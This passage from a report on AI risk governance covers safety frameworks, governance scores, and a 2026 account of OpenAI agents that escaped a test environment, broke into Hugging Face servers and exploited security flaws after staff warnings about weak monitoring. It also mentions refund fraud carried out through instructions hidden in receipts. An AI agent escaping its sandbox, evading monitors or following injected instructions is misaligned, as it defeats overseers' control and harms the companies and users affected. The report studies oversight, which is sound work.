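People can also meet a requirement only on paper. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies asked to prove human oversight of an AI system tend to point to an organisation chart. It wants to see a named reviewer with the authority to make decisions, the event that triggers an intervention, and a record of what happened when the system went wrong. A board's oversight can also be only symbolic, as Lowry and colleagues describe.

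Even a company that complies sincerely is protected only against the risks a rule covers. A refund assistant is not among the Commission's examples of high-risk uses, so Article 15's duty to resist attacks probably doesn't apply to it. The retailer could obey the AI Act in full and still lose $3.5 million to instructions hidden in receipts. It might even be worse off if preparing documents for its CV-screening tool used up the money and staff time needed to set up the $18,000 daily limit on refunds.

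No published study appears to have measured whether companies that meet any of these requirements suffer fewer successful attacks on their models. Until one does, managers can at least ask whether the proposed way of complying would make any difference to an attacker. For the lender, the answers might be:

| How the lender could respond to a demand | Would it hinder a client who is extracting customer records? |
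|---|---|
| Name an executive responsible for AI | No |
| Write down why it left out a control | No |
| Pay for an independent extraction test | Only if the lender fixes what the test finds |
| Adopt the training method | Yes, though some risk would remain |

The first two responses aren't worthless, because they give a worried engineer someone to call and a director something to challenge. But a CISO who uses a duty to win money should keep the duty and the risk apart in the request, so that the executives don't believe they have bought protection when they have bought proof. With an invented price for the test, the lender's CISO could write:

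> The bank's contract requires a yearly extraction test, which costs $30,000. The test will not protect our customers by itself. If it shows that clients can recover customer records, we will also need the training method, which costs $80,000 a year and somewhat reduces accuracy.

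## How do warnings reach the leadership of AI developers?

The lender's engineers have to explain extraction to people who may never have heard of it. At a company that builds AI models, many leaders already understand how a model can fail. But the model is the company's main product, and a warning about it can delay a launch. Staff there probably spend less effort explaining the danger and more arguing about deadlines and the strength of the evidence.

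### A warning that competes with a launch

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. Two employees had raised a related concern months earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a republished New York Times investigation, describes emails in which they told top executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no additional security measures followed, according to the New York Times passage reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026).

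The warning had reached the leadership directly and in writing, without passing through the committees that condense a CISO's report. *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the same investigation, reports that employees also said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its CISO, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions. They said the chief executive, Sam Altman, wasn't deeply involved.

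An executive can fully understand such a warning and still have a reason to launch. Suppose, with invented figures, that two more weeks of testing would cost a developer $100 million in delayed sales and cut the chance of a serious incident by one percentage point. If the incident would do $13 billion of damage, the testing saves $130 million on average and is worth doing. But if the developer would pay for only $1 billion of that damage, and other companies and the public would pay for the rest, the testing saves the developer only $10 million on average, less than the $100 million it costs.

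The executives' decision may look worse now than it did at the time. Journalists look for earlier warnings after a disaster, but rarely after an uneventful launch. If executives receive 50 such warnings a year and one comes true, it isn't obvious that they should have stopped for that one. But the executives reportedly responded by talking about the schedule, not about whether the employees were right.

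*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also missed some signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from tests, and failed to act on them. In October, OpenAI said that its new monitoring tools flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. This suggests that better monitoring, which the two employees had asked about, could have helped, although catching a known incident in a replay is easier than catching a new one live.

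The breach seems to have made OpenAI more willing to accept delays. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that by late October the company had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to a letter from members of Congress. Extra monitoring would probably have caused a far shorter delay.

### Agreeing in advance what counts as alarming

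A company can avoid some of these arguments by deciding which test results would count as alarming before anyone sees them. For example, it might decide in March that if a model completes more than five of ten simulated break-ins, it will not release the model until certain protections are in place. If the model completes seven in June, the testers don't have to persuade anyone that the result is alarming.

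Developers publish such thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, their policies for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defined capability levels and the protections each required. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before reaching the next level.

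A threshold can settle an argument only if people can tell whether a model has crossed it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework. The older version set a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, and gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The newer version refers only to "historical rates", so a tester who measured a doubling could no longer cite that example and would have to argue that a doubling counts as "substantially" faster.

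Companies can also remove a threshold. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, did not. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. xAI published no explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether it dropped the thresholds because Grok 4 exceeded them.

Google DeepMind's newer framework also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. A tester who reports an alarming result may therefore hear that a competitor's model can produce the same result.

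Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally in version 3.0 of its policy, released in February 2026, and explained the change at length. Anthropic (2026) said the new version included measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In a later update, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. There is a reasonable case for this flexibility, since a threshold written two years ahead may measure the wrong thing, and a company that stops alone may fall behind a less careful one. But an optional pause is much weaker than a required one for an employee with a worrying result, because someone still has to persuade the leadership.

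Thresholds also leave out most of the risks that worry the lender and the retailer. The frameworks typically cover two to four dangers, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. If an engineer at an AI developer finds that a model leaks customer records, there may be no threshold that applies. Thresholds also depend on the quality of the testing. The two OpenAI employees were worried about the testing itself, so a rule based on test results might not have helped them.

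### From the test team to the board

OpenAI's framework describes the longest formal route. Staff compile test results into a capabilities report and the planned protections into a safeguards report. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, judges how much risk would remain and advises the company's leaders, who decide. The leaders can also decide without the group. A committee of the board can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

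Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, similar reports went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversaw the policy. They made the decision and shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8. Its chapter on risk reports covers how to publish and redact them and how to select outside reviewers.

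The 2025 version also let employees bypass their managers by anonymously reporting breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. They could have a report about that officer's conduct passed to a board member. Anthropic promised a policy to protect them from retaliation, and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

In March 2026, Anthropic published an update that added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might violate the policy. The informal option could help an engineer who is unsure, because asking a question is easier than accusing a colleague. Both still cover only breaches of the policy, and an employee may believe that a launch is dangerous even if it follows every rule.

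Google DeepMind's framework gives much less detail about who receives a warning. It refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. The company's staff may have clearer internal instructions, but an outsider can't tell from the framework whom a worried researcher would need to convince.

### How the frameworks score

In an assessment for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0% to 100%. A framework scored 0% if it didn't mention the practice, 25% if it partly addressed it, and 75% if it described it in substantial detail. Vague wording, such as "we may consider", lowered the score. One researcher made the first assessment of the governance criteria, and two others reviewed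 all the scores.

Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The criteria describe an ideal drawn from industries with decades of practice, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a company is careless.

Stelling and colleagues scored AI developers on reporting risk to senior management and the board. OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 75%. Amazon and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 50%. Naver scored 10%, and xAI and Cohere scored 0%. Under Amazon's framework, the company's lawyers, the chief security officer and the senior vice president for the model's team must be told when a model has crossed a threshold.

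Companies did worse on assigning someone to challenge management. OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA scored 50%, Anthropic and Meta 25%, and the other seven 10% or less. Some of the higher scores look generous. NVIDIA received its score for interviewing engineering teams about capabilities and possible threats, which lets engineers speak but gives them no power to delay anything.

The table compares three leading developers on this and other parts of governance:

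| Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive responsible for risk | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| People who can challenge management | 25% | 50% | 10% or less |
| A board committee that oversees risk | 25% | 90% | 10% or less |
| Protected ways for staff to speak up | 90% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Risk governance overall | 49% | 35% | 12% |

OpenAI scored well for formal groups and Anthropic for protecting individuals who object. A framework combining the best governance practices of all 12 companies would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Companies could therefore improve considerably by copying each other, without waiting for new research.

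The scores measure only what companies promise in writing. OpenAI scored 75% for reporting to management and 90% for its advisory group, yet its executives reportedly told two worried employees that testing had to keep moving. Stelling and colleagues also point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results.

Two other details affect how to read the results. SaferAI contributed to G42's framework, which had the second-highest governance score (38%). Anthropic's scores are for the 2025 version of its policy, so they don't reflect later changes.

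Under a state law, SB-53, California can now fine a large AI developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. An employee can cite this risk when arguing with management, although $1 million is small compared with the cost of delaying a major launch. The law may also encourage companies to write "may" instead of "will" in their frameworks, since weaker commitments are harder to violate.

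### The dismissals at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, and METR published a detailed report in late August. But none of the 12 frameworks commits its company to letting evaluators publish their findings without interference.

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the breach, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

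OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for a breach of trust. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct, including several violations of its policies on handling information. In a public statement on October 9, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not publish the specific violations.

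The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak reported being told verbally that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that Wang had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, that the executive had granted this access for recruiting and that the IT department failed to remove it when asked. They say Wang then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

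Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure models can still be monitored. According to the letter, Balesni discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. They deny leaking information to the press about a model that was harder to monitor.

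OpenAI and the researchers disagree partly about how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say the company was developing the policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. People use that setting for ordinary privacy as well as to hide things, so it doesn't show what the researchers shared. The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

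Korbak and colleagues fear that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. This could happen even if all three broke a rule, because employees who don't know which rule it was may stop contacting METR as a precaution. But this is the researchers' own judgement, and no published survey appears to have measured whether OpenAI's staff now speak up less. The letter asks the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would protect OpenAI's confidential information as well as its employees.

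Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI on October 29 what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They noted that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter, in August, had not mentioned the two employees' warnings about monitoring. Politicians may therefore learn of an internal warning from a newspaper, even after asking the company about the incident.

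### Employees who wrote to the government

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

These employees would have had a reason to write to the government even if their managers had listened to every concern, because they were asking for something that no single company could provide. A chief executive can delay a launch but can't make competitors in other countries do the same. The letter therefore doesn't show that the employees had tried to persuade their managers and failed.

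The letter shows that many people who work at these companies think the pace of development needs outside attention. It also informed their employers, since OpenAI's leaders could hardly miss a letter signed by 394 of their staff. But it doesn't show how many employees disagreed, or whether the signatories had raised the matter internally first. It came out more than two months before the news of the dismissals, so it can't show whether OpenAI's staff would feel as free to sign today.

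Better evidence about internal channels would be a record of how many safety concerns employees raised, what management replied, and how often a concern changed a test or delayed a launch. The two employees' emails about monitoring would belong in it, but the public learned of them only because reporters saw them.
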